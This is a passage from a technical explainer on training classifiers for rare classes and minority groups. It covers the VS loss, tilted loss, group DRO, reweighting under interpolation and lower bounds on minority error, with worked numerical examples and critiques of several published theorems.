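where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) rises from 0 to 1. If all scores start at zero and there is no shift, σ is one half for every example and the pull is proportional to ω_yΔ_y. A multiplier of 0.41 therefore has the same initial effect as an importance weight of 0.41, and each minority example pulls less than half as hard as a majority example.

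The order reverses as the scores rise. When both examples score 1.9 on the correct side, they pull about equally hard. At a score of 10, the minority example pulls more than 140 times as hard, because the majority example's loss has almost vanished.

The shift can reduce the minority's early disadvantage. With ι_y = log(1/π_y), σ starts at 0.95 for the minority and 0.51 for the majority, which raises the ratio of the minority's pull to the majority's from 0.41 to 0.77. The minority's pull is still the weaker of the two. The shift that follows from the multiclass formula is log 19 ≈ 2.94 for the minority and −2.94 for the majority, which raises the ratio to about 7.9. The minority's shift is nearly the same in both cases, but the second choice also weakens the majority's initial pull.

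Kini and colleagues compared the CDT loss and the VS loss in a simulation with 30 training examples and 50 features. Both approached the cost-sensitive SVM, but the VS loss reached a low balanced error orders of magnitude faster.

### What the margin ratio does to the errors

The theorem identifies the boundary that training approaches, but not how well it classifies new data. To predict that, Kini and colleagues assumed that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud around its own centre. They let the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together, with d/n fixed and high enough for the training data to be separable. The error rates then approach

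minority error = Q(a + s)
majority error = Q(b − s)
s = κ(δ − 1)/(δ + 1)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For an ordinary SVM, a and b are the distances from the boundary to the minority and majority centres, and κ is the margin. The boundary moves by s, which rises from 0 at δ = 1 towards κ as δ grows.

The table uses invented values: a = 0.5, b = 2.5, κ = 1.5 and a minority share of 10%.

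| Margin ratio δ | Minority error | Majority error | Balanced error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary SVM) | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| limit as δ grows | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

A small increase in δ lowers both the balanced error and the overall error here, and Kini and colleagues found the same in their own calculations. Beyond that point, lowering the balanced error raises the overall error. The balanced error is lowest where the two classes have equal errors, which requires a shift of (b − a)/2. If that shift is more than κ, no margin ratio can achieve it, and the balanced error keeps falling as δ grows.

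The same analysis can be used to compare the cost-sensitive SVM with undersampling. When the minority makes up 5% of the data, balancing the classes by undersampling discards 90% of the examples and makes d/n ten times as high. In simulations with a 5% minority, the cost-sensitive SVM with the best δ had lower balanced and overall errors than an SVM trained after undersampling, at every value of d/n tested.

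To study groups, Kini and colleagues examined a case with two equally common classes and a minority group that made up 5% of the examples. The group centres lay in perpendicular directions, so features that helped with one group did not help with the other. The ordinary SVM had the lowest overall error and the largest equal-opportunity gap. Raising δ narrowed the gap but increased the overall error. The gap closed completely at one value of δ, which was higher when there were more features per training example.

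### Adding a spurious feature

That group model has no attribute that predicts the label. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) added one in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. In their model, some features depend on the label and others on the attribute, which agrees with the label in the majority group and disagrees with it in the minority group. All the features have Gaussian noise.

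They proved that the worst-group error of a linear classifier trained with the VS loss is at most Q(cS/√d), where c is a positive constant and S is the combined strength of the two signals, measured by their squared lengths. The bound approaches zero if S grows faster than √d, however unequal the groups are. The bound requires that the attribute's signal be no stronger than the label's and that each multiplier be within a factor of two of the group's share of the data. For the LA loss, they proved a lower bound on the error. In some settings, this error stays above a fixed positive value for every choice of ω and ι, while the VS loss's error approaches zero.

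The reason is easiest to see when there are far more features than examples. The noise vectors of any two examples are then nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can give each training example exactly the required score, 1/Δ on the correct side. The weights w are roughly the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label and by 1/Δ.

In the invented dataset, the LA loss has Δ = 1 for every example. The label's signal enters the sum 95 + 5 = 100 times and the attribute's signal 95 − 5 = 90 times, so the classifier relies on both. Setting Δ to 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority makes each group's examples count for 100 in total, so the label's signal enters 200 times and the attribute's cancels out. Importance weights are meant to produce the same balance, but their effect disappears if training continues long enough.

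The proof also needs a suitable shift, such as ι = −2 log Δ, to give the minority enough influence at the start. Behnia and colleagues could not rule out that this requirement is an artefact of the proof.

One of their examples is impossible as stated, because d^(1/8) training examples with a majority d^(5/16) times the size of the minority would include less than one minority example. The contrast between the losses does hold for other values, such as d^0.2 examples, a size ratio of d^0.15 and a signal strength of d^0.55. But then there are only on the order of d^0.05 minority examples, and the guarantee improves very slowly as d grows.

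The theorem also requires d to exceed n² log n by a constant factor. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so n² alone is about 23 million, but the pretrained network that Kini and colleagues used in some of their Waterbirds tests produces 512 features.

### How large the margin ratio should be

In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) studied two Gaussian classes with centres at equal distances on either side of the origin. They found that the best margin ratio makes the two classes' errors equal. When the minority share π is small, this ratio grows roughly as √(1/π), so a minority with a quarter of the share needs about twice the margin ratio.

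Under the rule Δ_y = (N_y/N_max)^γ, this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. The theorem of Behnia and colleagues uses an exponent of 1, up to a factor of two. Kini and colleagues used 0.3 for Waterbirds, and their best exponents for the VS loss on imbalanced CIFAR were between 0.05 and 0.2. The two theories assume different kinds of data, and an engineer would still need to check either theory's value on validation data.

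Lyu and colleagues also considered extreme imbalance, with the minority's share falling towards zero as the number of features grows. The outcome depends on the number of features per minority example, d/n₊, and on the distance r from the origin to each class's centre:

- If d/n₊ is well below r², an ordinary SVM already classifies both classes well.
- If it is between r² and r⁴, an ordinary SVM gets almost every minority example wrong, while a suitable margin ratio brings both errors close to zero.
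- If it is well above r⁴, the balanced error is close to 50% or higher for every margin ratio.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and r² is 20. Ignoring constant factors, the boundary needs no adjustment with more than about 500 minority examples, and no adjustment helps with fewer than about 25. In between, the margin ratio makes a large difference. The ratio can correct the boundary's position but not its direction, which the classifier has to learn from the data.

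### From linear classifiers to deep networks

All of these results assume fixed features. A deep network learns its features and its final layer together, so the multipliers can also change the features. They might improve the features for the minority, or slow training enough to make the features worse. Kini and colleagues name fixed features as the main limit of their theory, and Lyu and colleagues leave the effect of imbalance on feature learning to future work.

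The theory applies more directly when engineers freeze a trained network's features and fit only the final layer. If the frozen features separate the training examples, the boundary converges to that of the cost-sensitive or group-sensitive SVM. With two unequal classes and a free intercept, the VS loss then only moves the threshold of an ordinary classifier in the limit. Any further benefit in a deep network must come from the features or from stopping training before the limit.

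In one experiment with a deep network on imbalanced CIFAR-10, using a shift as well as the multipliers improved balanced accuracy after 200 passes through the data, but most of the improvement had disappeared after 300. This is consistent with the linear theory, in which the shift speeds up training and the multipliers determine the final classifier. It doesn't prove that the network approaches a cost-sensitive SVM, or that its features would be the same under another loss.

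## The tilted loss: more weight for examples with high loss

Group DRO and the VS loss treat all members of a group alike. The tilted loss can work without groups, because it weights each example according to the model's current loss on it. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a general replacement for the average loss. The formula is older. Statisticians use exponential tilting to study rare events, and optimisation researchers have used it since the 1970s as a smooth substitute for the maximum.

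### The formula and its limits

For n training examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the tilted loss is

R(t) = (1/t) · log[ (1/n) · Σ exp(tℓᵢ) ]

The engineer chooses the tilt t, which can be any number except zero. If every example has the same loss, the logarithm undoes the exponential and R(t) equals that loss. If the losses differ and t is positive, the exponential gives the high ones more weight, so R(t) is higher than the average loss.

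For t close to zero, R(t) is approximately the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so it approaches the average as t approaches zero. For large t, the highest loss dominates the sum. R(t) lies between the highest loss minus (log n)/t and the highest loss, so it approaches the highest loss as t grows. As t falls towards minus infinity, R(t) approaches the lowest loss.

The table applies the formula to the invented dataset of 100 examples. One model does poorly on the minority, with a loss of 0.2 on the majority and 1.5 on the minority. The alternative has a loss of 0.26 on the majority and 0.5 on the minority. The second column gives the minority's share of the weight under the first model.

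| Tilt t | Minority's share of the weight | Tilted loss of the model that fails the minority | Tilted loss of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4% | 0.224 | 0.270 |
| 0 (average loss) | 5% | 0.265 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.325 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.442 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.906 | 0.282 |
| limit as t grows | 100% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The alternative has the lower tilted loss for every t above about 0.17, so even a mild tilt reverses the ranking by average loss.

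### The weight of each example

The weights in the table come from the gradient. Differentiating R(t) gives

∇R(t) = Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(tℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tℓⱼ)

The tilted loss therefore weights each example's gradient in proportion to exp(t × loss). At t = 2, a minority example with a loss of 1.5 has exp(2 × 1.3) ≈ 13.5 times the weight of a majority example with a loss of 0.2. Five such minority examples have 41% of the total weight.

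Group DRO's training algorithm also uses exponential weights, but it adds up the differences in loss over all of training, while the tilted weights depend only on the current losses. If the two losses fall from 1.5 and 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.02, the ratio of the weights at t = 2 drops from 13.5 to 1.3. The same t can therefore have a strong effect at the start of training and a weak one by the end. The right value of t also depends on the scale of the loss, because doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling t.

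### What happens as the tilt grows

Li and colleagues state two theorems about the model that minimises R(t). For positive t, raising the tilt never lowers the model's average loss and never raises its maximum loss. Raising the tilt also lowers the variance of the losses, whatever the sign of t.

For any model, including a neural network, the minimiser at t = 0 has by definition the lowest possible average loss, and the minimiser in the limit of large t has the lowest possible maximum loss. The theorems also show that the change between these two ends is steady, but Li and colleagues proved them only for generalised linear models, a family of classical statistical models that does not include neural networks.

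The formal condition is narrower than that name suggests. Each loss must equal A(θ) − θ·T(x), where A is a convex function shared by all examples and T(x) is a list of numbers describing the example. The difference between two examples' losses is then linear in the parameters θ. Li and colleagues list the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, as one that qualifies, but the difference between two logistic losses is generally not linear in θ.

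The variance theorem can fail even when the condition holds. In one counterexample, there are two parameters, A(θ) is half the squared length of θ, and there are 2,000 examples: 999 with T = (10, 5), 999 with T = (10, −5) and two with T = (1, 4). The variance of the losses is about 8 at t = 0 and approaches 156 as t grows. The proof assumes that a product of positive definite matrices is positive definite, which is not true in general. The proof about average and maximum loss makes the same assumption.

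A later paper by Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, proves the weaker result that a small increase in t lowers the variance calculated with the tilted weights. These weights are equal at t = 0, so a small positive tilt reduces the ordinary variance. For larger tilts, we can reasonably expect that raising t steadily increases the average loss and lowers the maximum loss, but this is not guaranteed.

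### A worst case with a penalty

The tilted loss is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation. Suppose an adversary may give the training examples any weights qᵢ that add up to one, but pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is the relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by 1/t. For positive t, the worst the adversary can do is

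max over q of [ Σ qᵢℓᵢ − (1/t) · Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ) ]

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another must leave the value unchanged, so ℓᵢ − (1/t) log(nqᵢ) is the same for every example. So qᵢ is proportional to exp(tℓᵢ), and the adversary's best choice is the tilted weights. For these weights, log(nqᵢ) = t(ℓᵢ − R(t)). Substituting this into the penalty cancels the weighted average of the losses and leaves R(t).

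In the invented dataset at t = 2, the adversary puts 41% of the weight on the minority, which raises the weighted average loss from 0.265 to 0.739. Subtracting the penalty of 0.297 gives the tilted loss, 0.442. A larger t weakens the penalty, and without the penalty the adversary would put all the weight on the examples with the highest loss.

Another way to restrain the adversary is to cap the weights. If no example may have more than 1/α times its ordinary weight, the worst case is the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses. Finance researchers call this the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Oren and colleagues cap the weights of topics in the same way, and Soma and colleagues cap the weights of groups.

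The relative entropy of capped weights is at most log(1/α). The formula above then implies, for every positive t,

CVaR ≤ R(t) + (1/t) · log(1/α)

Lowering the tilted loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the average of the worst losses, though this limit can be well above the average itself. For the model that fails the minority, the 10% of examples with the highest loss are the five minority examples and five from the majority, and their average loss is 0.85. The lowest limit that any choice of t gives is 1.35, at t of about 3.8.

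### Tilting by group and in two levels

If the training data have group labels, an engineer can tilt the groups' losses instead of the examples' losses. Li and colleagues combine the two in one formula:

J(t, τ) = (1/t) · log[ Σ_g (n_g/n) · exp(t R_g(τ)) ]

Here n_g is the size of group g, and R_g(τ) is the tilted loss within that group, with tilt τ. If τ equals t, the formula gives the ordinary tilted loss over all examples. If τ is zero, R_g is the group's average loss, and the weights depend only on differences between groups. The groups can be classes, combinations of label and attribute, or annotators. If they are annotators, a negative t gives less weight to those whose labels the model fits badly.

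The two tilts can have opposite signs. A positive tilt across groups gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, while a negative tilt within each group gives less weight to individual examples with a high loss, which may be mislabeled.

Suppose that five of the 95 majority examples in the invented dataset are mislabelled. The model gives the true class of a majority example a probability of 82%, so a wrong label gets 18% and a loss of 1.71. That is higher than the 1.5 of a minority example. The total weight then divides as follows:

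| Tilt | 90 correct majority examples | 5 mislabelled majority examples | 5 minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| By example, t = 2 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| By group, t = 2 | 59% | 3% | 38% |
| Two levels, t = 2 and τ = −2 | 60% | 0.2% | 40% |

The second row shows the main risk of the method. The tilted loss doesn't use group labels, so it gives more weight to any example with a high loss, whether the example comes from a rare group or has a wrong label. A stronger tilt makes this problem worse, and at t = 5 the mislabelled examples have 73% of the weight while the minority still has 26%. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen t can give biased or corrupted data more influence than ordinary training does.

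Group tilting largely avoids the problem, because the 90 correct examples keep the majority's average loss low. It helps less when the wrong labels are in a small group, where a few of them can raise the average loss a lot.

The negative inner tilt also reduces the weight of examples that are correctly labeled but difficult. If the groups are classes and the data contain a spurious correlation, these may be the very examples that need more weight. On Waterbirds, a negative tilt within the waterbird class would reduce the weight of any waterbird on land that the model misclassifies.

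### Group size still counts

With τ = 0, a group's weight is proportional to n_g · exp(t L_g), where L_g is its average loss. In the invented dataset, the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's is (5/95) · exp(1.3t), so the minority gets half of the total weight only when t reaches about 2.3. If the two groups' losses become equal, the ratio returns to 5/95, as in training on average loss. At any finite t, a small group therefore gets extra weight only while its loss is higher than the others'.

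The remaining gap has an upper limit. Let p be the smallest group's share of the data. The sum in J includes every group's own term, so no group's average loss can exceed J by more than (1/t) · log(1/p). The model that minimises J also has a J no higher than that of the group DRO solution, whose J is at most its highest group loss. Together, these facts give

highest group loss under group tilting ≤ lowest possible highest group loss + (1/t) · log(1/p)

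The argument holds without convexity, provided that training finds the true minimum. For Waterbirds, p is 56/4,795, so the last term is 4.45/t. This term shrinks to zero as t grows, so group tilting approaches group DRO.

The earlier example with one parameter θ and group losses of θ² and 4(1 − θ)² shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the group with a loss of 4(1 − θ)² makes up 5% of the data. Minimizing the average loss leaves that group with a loss of 2.73. Group tilting reduces it to 1.38 at t = 1, 0.59 at t = 10 and 0.46 at t = 100, compared with 0.44 for group DRO.

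Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in principal component analysis, a method that compresses data into fewer dimensions. With borrowers grouped by education, a group tilt of t = 200 made the two groups' losses almost equal and matched an existing method that minimises the larger of the two losses. A tilt of 10 narrowed the gap less.

### Training with a tilt

For any finite t, the tilted loss is smooth if the individual losses are, whereas their maximum has kinks where two losses cross. If the individual losses are convex, the tilted loss is also convex for positive t. It can become nonconvex when t is strongly negative, so Li and colleagues start at t = 0 and lower t gradually.

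Large tilts slow training down. For strongly convex losses and gradients computed on the full dataset, Li and colleagues proved a bound on the number of steps that grows roughly in proportion to t. Their bound for training on random examples grows exponentially with t. They saw a milder slowdown in the principal component experiments, however, and suspect that the exponential growth comes from their method of proof.

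Training on small batches is another difficulty, because an example's correct weight depends on the loss of every other training example. Li and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running estimate of R(t) and gives each example in the batch the weight exp(t(ℓ − R(t))). To weight groups, it draws each group with probability proportional to n_g · exp(t R_g), much as Soma and colleagues' algorithm draws groups according to their current weights.

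Without a running estimate, the tilt disappears when examples arrive one at a time, because with n = 1 the formula becomes (1/t) · log exp(tℓ), which equals ℓ. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) drops the logarithm and minimises exp(tℓ)/t instead. The gradient is exp(tℓ) · ∇ℓ, so each example keeps its exponential weight and the algorithm stores nothing extra. Over a full dataset, this objective has the same minimisers as the tilted loss, because the logarithm does not change how models rank.

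But the weights no longer have to add up to one, so a positive tilt can produce very large steps. At t = 2, a loss of 5 multiplies the gradient by about 22,000. In one experiment with t = 0.5, Yıldırım and colleagues had to reduce the step size to a hundredth of its usual value. They tested the method only on artificial data. In a stream where 10% of the examples belonged to a rare class, the model found more of those examples with a tilt of 0.2 but raised more false alarms. With a tilt of −0.2, it missed about half of them.

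Theory on how well tilted models do on new data has mostly covered negative tilts. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the tilted loss on the training data and the average loss on new data. Its main results allow occasional very large losses. If the average squared loss is bounded and the tilt shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, the gap shrinks at the same rate. These bounds support using a negative tilt against outliers. They don't cover the positive tilt that helps minority groups, and they concern the average loss on new data rather than the loss of the worst group.

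### How the three objectives relate

| Objective | Labels needed besides the class | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | group of every training example | weights of groups |
| VS loss for rare classes | none | margins of classes |
| VS loss for rare groups | group of every training example | margins of groups |
| Tilted loss by example | none | weights of examples |
| Tilted loss by group | group of every training example | weights of groups |

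Of these methods, only tilting the loss over individual examples can help a rare group within a class when the training data has no group labels. Choosing t by worst-group accuracy still requires some validation examples with group labels.

The difference between weights and margins matters most when a model can fit every training example. Suppose a majority example has a score of 10 on the correct side and a minority example has a score of 5. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.00005 and 0.0067, and a tilt of 2 gives the minority example only 1.3% more weight. Group DRO's weights also make little difference to losses this small. Under the VS loss, with multipliers of 1 for the majority and 0.41 for the minority, the gradient with respect to the score is more than 1,000 times as large for the minority example as for the majority example, compared with about 150 times under ordinary cross-entropy.

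## What mathematical theory says about the limits of these methods

Theory points to two limits. The first is that weights on the training examples stop affecting a model that fits all of those examples, though a different loss function can avoid this problem. The second is that a small minority sample may not contain enough information for any method to classify the minority well, whatever loss function it uses.

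### Zero loss satisfies every objective

Cross-entropy and the other usual losses are never negative, so the average loss, the highest group loss and the tilted loss cannot go below zero. A model with zero loss on every training example has a value of zero on all three (its tilted loss is (1/t) · log 1 = 0 for any tilt t), so it is optimal for all of them. Sagawa and colleagues made this argument for average loss and group DRO, and it also covers any fixed set of importance weights.

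In practice, cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it, and many different models can come equally close, so the choice of objective could still affect which model training approaches. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) showed that when a linear classifier can separate the data, training with any fixed weights approaches the same model, the ordinary SVM. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that giving an example a weight of 20 has the same effect as including 20 copies of it, and copies don't change which examples lie nearest to the boundary.

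### Weights that change during training

Group DRO and the tilted loss change their weights during training, so a result about fixed weights doesn't cover them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues studied the class of methods that give each example a weight at every step and then reduce the weighted average loss, in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022).

The simplest theorem applies to a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and is trained with squared loss. The training inputs must be linearly independent. If the training loss approaches zero, the final model depends on the training data and the starting parameters but not on how the examples were weighted.

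Suppose the model has three parameters and is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each correction is a weighted sum of these inputs, so it can change only the first two parameters. Only one setting of those two fits both labels, and the third parameter stays where it started. The weights on the examples affect how the model gets to this solution, but not the solution itself.

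The training loss approaches zero if the steps are small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. The tilted loss's weights approach 1/n as the losses approach zero, which is consistent with this condition. Group DRO's weights don't have to settle, but they did in a small test by Zhai and colleagues, who trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits (five 0s and one 1). Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

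With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, so the theorem is about their direction. For any example weights that stay above some positive level, if the training loss approaches zero and the direction converges, it converges to the direction of the ordinary SVM. The VS loss avoids this result because its multiplier changes the scores inside the loss.

Zhai and colleagues also extended the squared-loss theorem to very wide neural networks. For layers of width k, the predictions of a reweighted network and an ordinary one differ by at most the order of k^(−1/4), so making the layers 16 times as wide halves the bound. But networks this wide behave almost like linear models, and their features hardly change during training, whereas the networks engineers use do learn features. The theorem also assumes unlimited training, and engineers often stop early.

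### How much regularisation it takes

A penalty on changes to the parameters can keep the training loss above zero, but a weak penalty has little effect. For wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary unregularised training by at most the order of √ε. In the six-image test, all three methods still reached the same model with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 the training losses stayed above zero and the models differed.

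The theorem for the logistic loss is much weaker. It guarantees the same predicted class only for inputs beyond a certain distance from the boundary, which is proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε), where ε is the training loss. Lowering the training loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces this distance by only 45%. A reweighted network could therefore still classify many inputs near the boundary differently, even with a very low training loss.

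In their experiments with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues needed a penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. Their Waterbirds model still classified 99.1% of its training images correctly. A strong penalty keeps the scores small, and cross-entropy stays well above zero when scores are small, even if the predictions are correct. The loss has to stay high enough for the weights to matter, but this doesn't require a large drop in accuracy.

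Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also restored some of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that a penalty is an awkward way to control the effect of the importance weights, because engineers have no guide to how strong to make the penalty.

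### Models too small to fit the data

Weights also keep their effect when a model can't fit every example. This often happens in last-layer retraining, where engineers keep a trained network's features and fit only its final linear layer again. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed this case for two Gaussian classes and squared loss. Let π be the minority's share of the data, r the number of majority examples per minority example, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that gives both classes the same error is

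r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

With unlimited data, δ is zero and the formula gives the usual weight, r. With a 20% minority and one feature for every five examples, r is 4 but the formula gives 7. If each class's centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres, a weight of 7 gives both classes an error of 5.5%. Undersampling also makes the errors equal, but they are higher, at 9.1%, because it discards 60% of the data.

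The formula requires δ to be less than 2π, which means there must be fewer features than twice the number of minority examples. For instance, 100 features require more than 50 minority examples. With fewer examples, the minority has a higher error than the majority at any finite weight.

### When discarding examples helps

Undersampling amounts to giving the discarded examples a weight of zero, so the theorems of Zhai and colleagues don't rule out that it helps. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues found in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) that the benefit depends on how the data are distributed.

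Suppose each input is a single number and the classes don't overlap in the training data. An ordinary SVM puts the boundary halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. Larger samples tend to contain more extreme values. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, compared with 2.51 for 100 draws. With 1,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the boundary therefore lies about 0.37 standard deviations too close to the minority. Reducing the majority to 100 examples removes this bias.

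If the values are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest of 1,000 draws is 0.998 on average and the highest of 100 is 0.980. Undersampling then moves the boundary by less than 0.01, which makes almost no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved results of this kind for unequal classes and for unequal groups within classes. In the case of groups, the extreme majority examples can also rotate the boundary.

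### A loss with a longer tail

Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect because of the shape of cross-entropy. As in the derivation for the VS loss, when an example's score is high on the correct side of the decision boundary, a weight of 20 amounts to shifting that score by about 3. The shift stays the same size as the score grows, so it makes little difference when the score reaches 100.

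Their polynomially tailed loss falls more slowly. Above a chosen score β, it is

ℓ(z) = 1 / (z − β + 1)^α

where α is a positive number. Below β, an ordinary loss such as a rescaled cross-entropy takes over. For large z the loss is close to 1/z^α, and a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the score by w^(1/α). With α = 1, a weight of 20 makes a score of 100 count as 5 and a score of 1,000 count as 50, so the weight never fades. It works like the multiplier in the VS loss.

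For linear classifiers and separable data, Wang and colleagues proved that training approaches the direction that minimises

Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

where mᵢ is example i's distance from the boundary. Examples with larger weights therefore end up farther from the boundary.

The best weights can be far larger than the usual ones. When there are many more features than examples, training can set each example's score almost independently, and the squared length of the parameter vector is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared scores. If α = 1 and the vector's length is fixed, the weighted sum above is smallest when each example's score is proportional to the cube root of its weight.

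In the invented dataset of 95 majority and 5 minority examples, the usual relative weight of 19 makes a minority score only 2.7 times as high as a majority score. The minority then contributes 5 × 2.7 ≈ 13 to the classifier, compared with 95 from the majority. The two contributions are equal when minority scores are 19 times as high, which requires a weight of 19³ = 6,859.

Wang and colleagues proved that weights close to r³ can bring the error on balanced test data close to zero as the number of features grows. In some of the same settings, the ordinary SVM's error stays at 12.5% or more because the minority has little influence on the classifier. The proof assumes that the class centres are perpendicular and that the distance between them grows fast enough with the number of features.

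They also trained neural networks until they fit every training example. One dataset contained cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1, and the other was 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in its smallest group. With importance weights, the new loss scored up to nine percentage points higher than cross-entropy. Larger weights improved its score further, although training became unstable before they reached the cube of the original weights.

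Both the new loss and the VS loss need well-chosen settings. After tuning, the new loss did about as well as the VS loss on CelebA and scored two points lower on cats and dogs, a difference within the uncertainty. The VS loss had scored only 58.6% on cats and dogs with settings from the published range, and a wider search raised its score by ten points.

### Letting the adversary set the margins

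Group DRO can be seen as a game in which an adversary puts weight on the groups with high loss and the model is trained to lower the weighted loss. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, 2024) makes two changes to this game for models that fit all their training data.

In the bilevel method, the model minimises its loss on the training data, while an adversary measures each group's error on held-out data and maximises that error. The adversary uses held-out data because a model that fits all its training data has almost no training loss on any group, so the training losses are of little use for predicting which group the model will do badly on when it sees new inputs.

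The loss can also use the adversary's weights to change the margins. Let q be a group's weight and u the score of a correctly classified example. As u grows, the loss gradually replaces u with u/q. A high score of 8 then counts as 10 in a group with weight 0.8 and as 40 in a group with weight 0.2, so the group with the larger weight needs a higher score to reach the same low loss. For a linear classifier on separable data, the required scores are proportional to the weights.

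This adjustment resembles the VS loss, but the engineer doesn't have to decide in advance which group needs the larger margin. It also leaves the scores of misclassified examples unchanged, so it avoids the disadvantage that the VS loss's multiplier can give the minority at the start of training.

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including HAM10K (images of skin lesions) and German Credit (records of loan applicants). The table gives the error on the worst group.

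| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Bilevel group DRO | Bilevel group DRO with adjusted margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8% | 33.2% | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0% | 25.5% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Adult | 44.1% | 24.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| HAM10K | 16.1% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| German Credit | 100% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 63.8% |

Using held-out errors lowered the worst group's error on every dataset, though the change on Adult was within the spread between runs. Adjusting the margins clearly helped only on Waterbirds. The VS loss with the same held-out adversary did almost as well there, with a worst-group error of 10.3%. The German Credit results varied by more than 20 points between splits of the data, so they are weak evidence.

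### How the number of minority examples limits accuracy

Even a method whose weights never lose their effect has to learn about the minority group from a few examples. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) examines how well any method can do under this constraint.

In this model of label shift, each input x is a number between 0 and 1. One class is rare in training, but both are equally common at test time. Each class has a density, a curve that shows how common each value of x is in that class. The curve's slope is never steeper than 1. A method's excess error is its test error minus that of the best possible classifier.

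Chatterji and colleagues proved that for every method there are densities for which the expected excess error is at least

1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of minority examples. They also proved that a simple method based on undersampling never has an expected excess error above C/n_min^(1/3), for some constant C. No method's worst-case error can therefore fall at a faster rate, and undersampling achieves this rate. Halving either bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The number of majority examples doesn't appear in either bound.

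The lower bound describes how fast error can fall as the number of minority examples grows, but it is far too small to predict an actual error. For 100 minority examples, it is 0.04 percentage points.

The proof divides the range of x into K equal bins. Within each bin, a class's density is either flat or slightly higher on one side. The limit on the slope makes this difference smaller in narrower bins. With 1,000 minority examples and 10 bins, each bin contains about 100 of them. If the minority density is higher on the left, the expected split is 50.6 on the left and 49.4 on the right. Each count varies randomly by about 7, so the method can't reliably determine which side is higher.

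Detecting a relative difference of about 1/K takes about K² examples in a bin, or K³ across all K bins. When K is close to n_min^(1/3), the minority sample is too small to reveal the pattern, and the resulting mistakes add an error of order 1/K. More majority examples don't help, because even if the majority density were known exactly, the minority sample would still be too small to show whether the minority density is above or below the majority density.

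The undersampling method keeps n_min examples of each class, divides the range into about n_min^(1/3) bins and predicts the more common class in each bin. Fewer bins would be too wide to capture how the densities change, and more bins would make too many predictions depend on random variation.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves another lower bound, this one on the equal-opportunity gap. It covers any learning procedure, including those that tune the decision threshold or add artificial examples to balance the data.

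### When the groups overlap

Majority examples can help if they resemble minority examples. In a second model, Chatterji and colleagues let two groups differ in which inputs are common, while the probability of each label for a given input is the same in both. The overlap τ is the area that the two groups' densities share, from 0 for groups with no inputs in common to 1 for identical groups. The worst-case excess error of any method is at least 1/(200 · N^(1/3)), where the effective sample size is

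N = n_min · (2 − τ) + n_maj · τ

and n_maj is the number of majority examples. The table uses 100 minority and 1,000 majority examples.

| Overlap τ | Effective sample size N | Majority examples that add as much to N as one minority example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 209 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 650 | 3 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1 |

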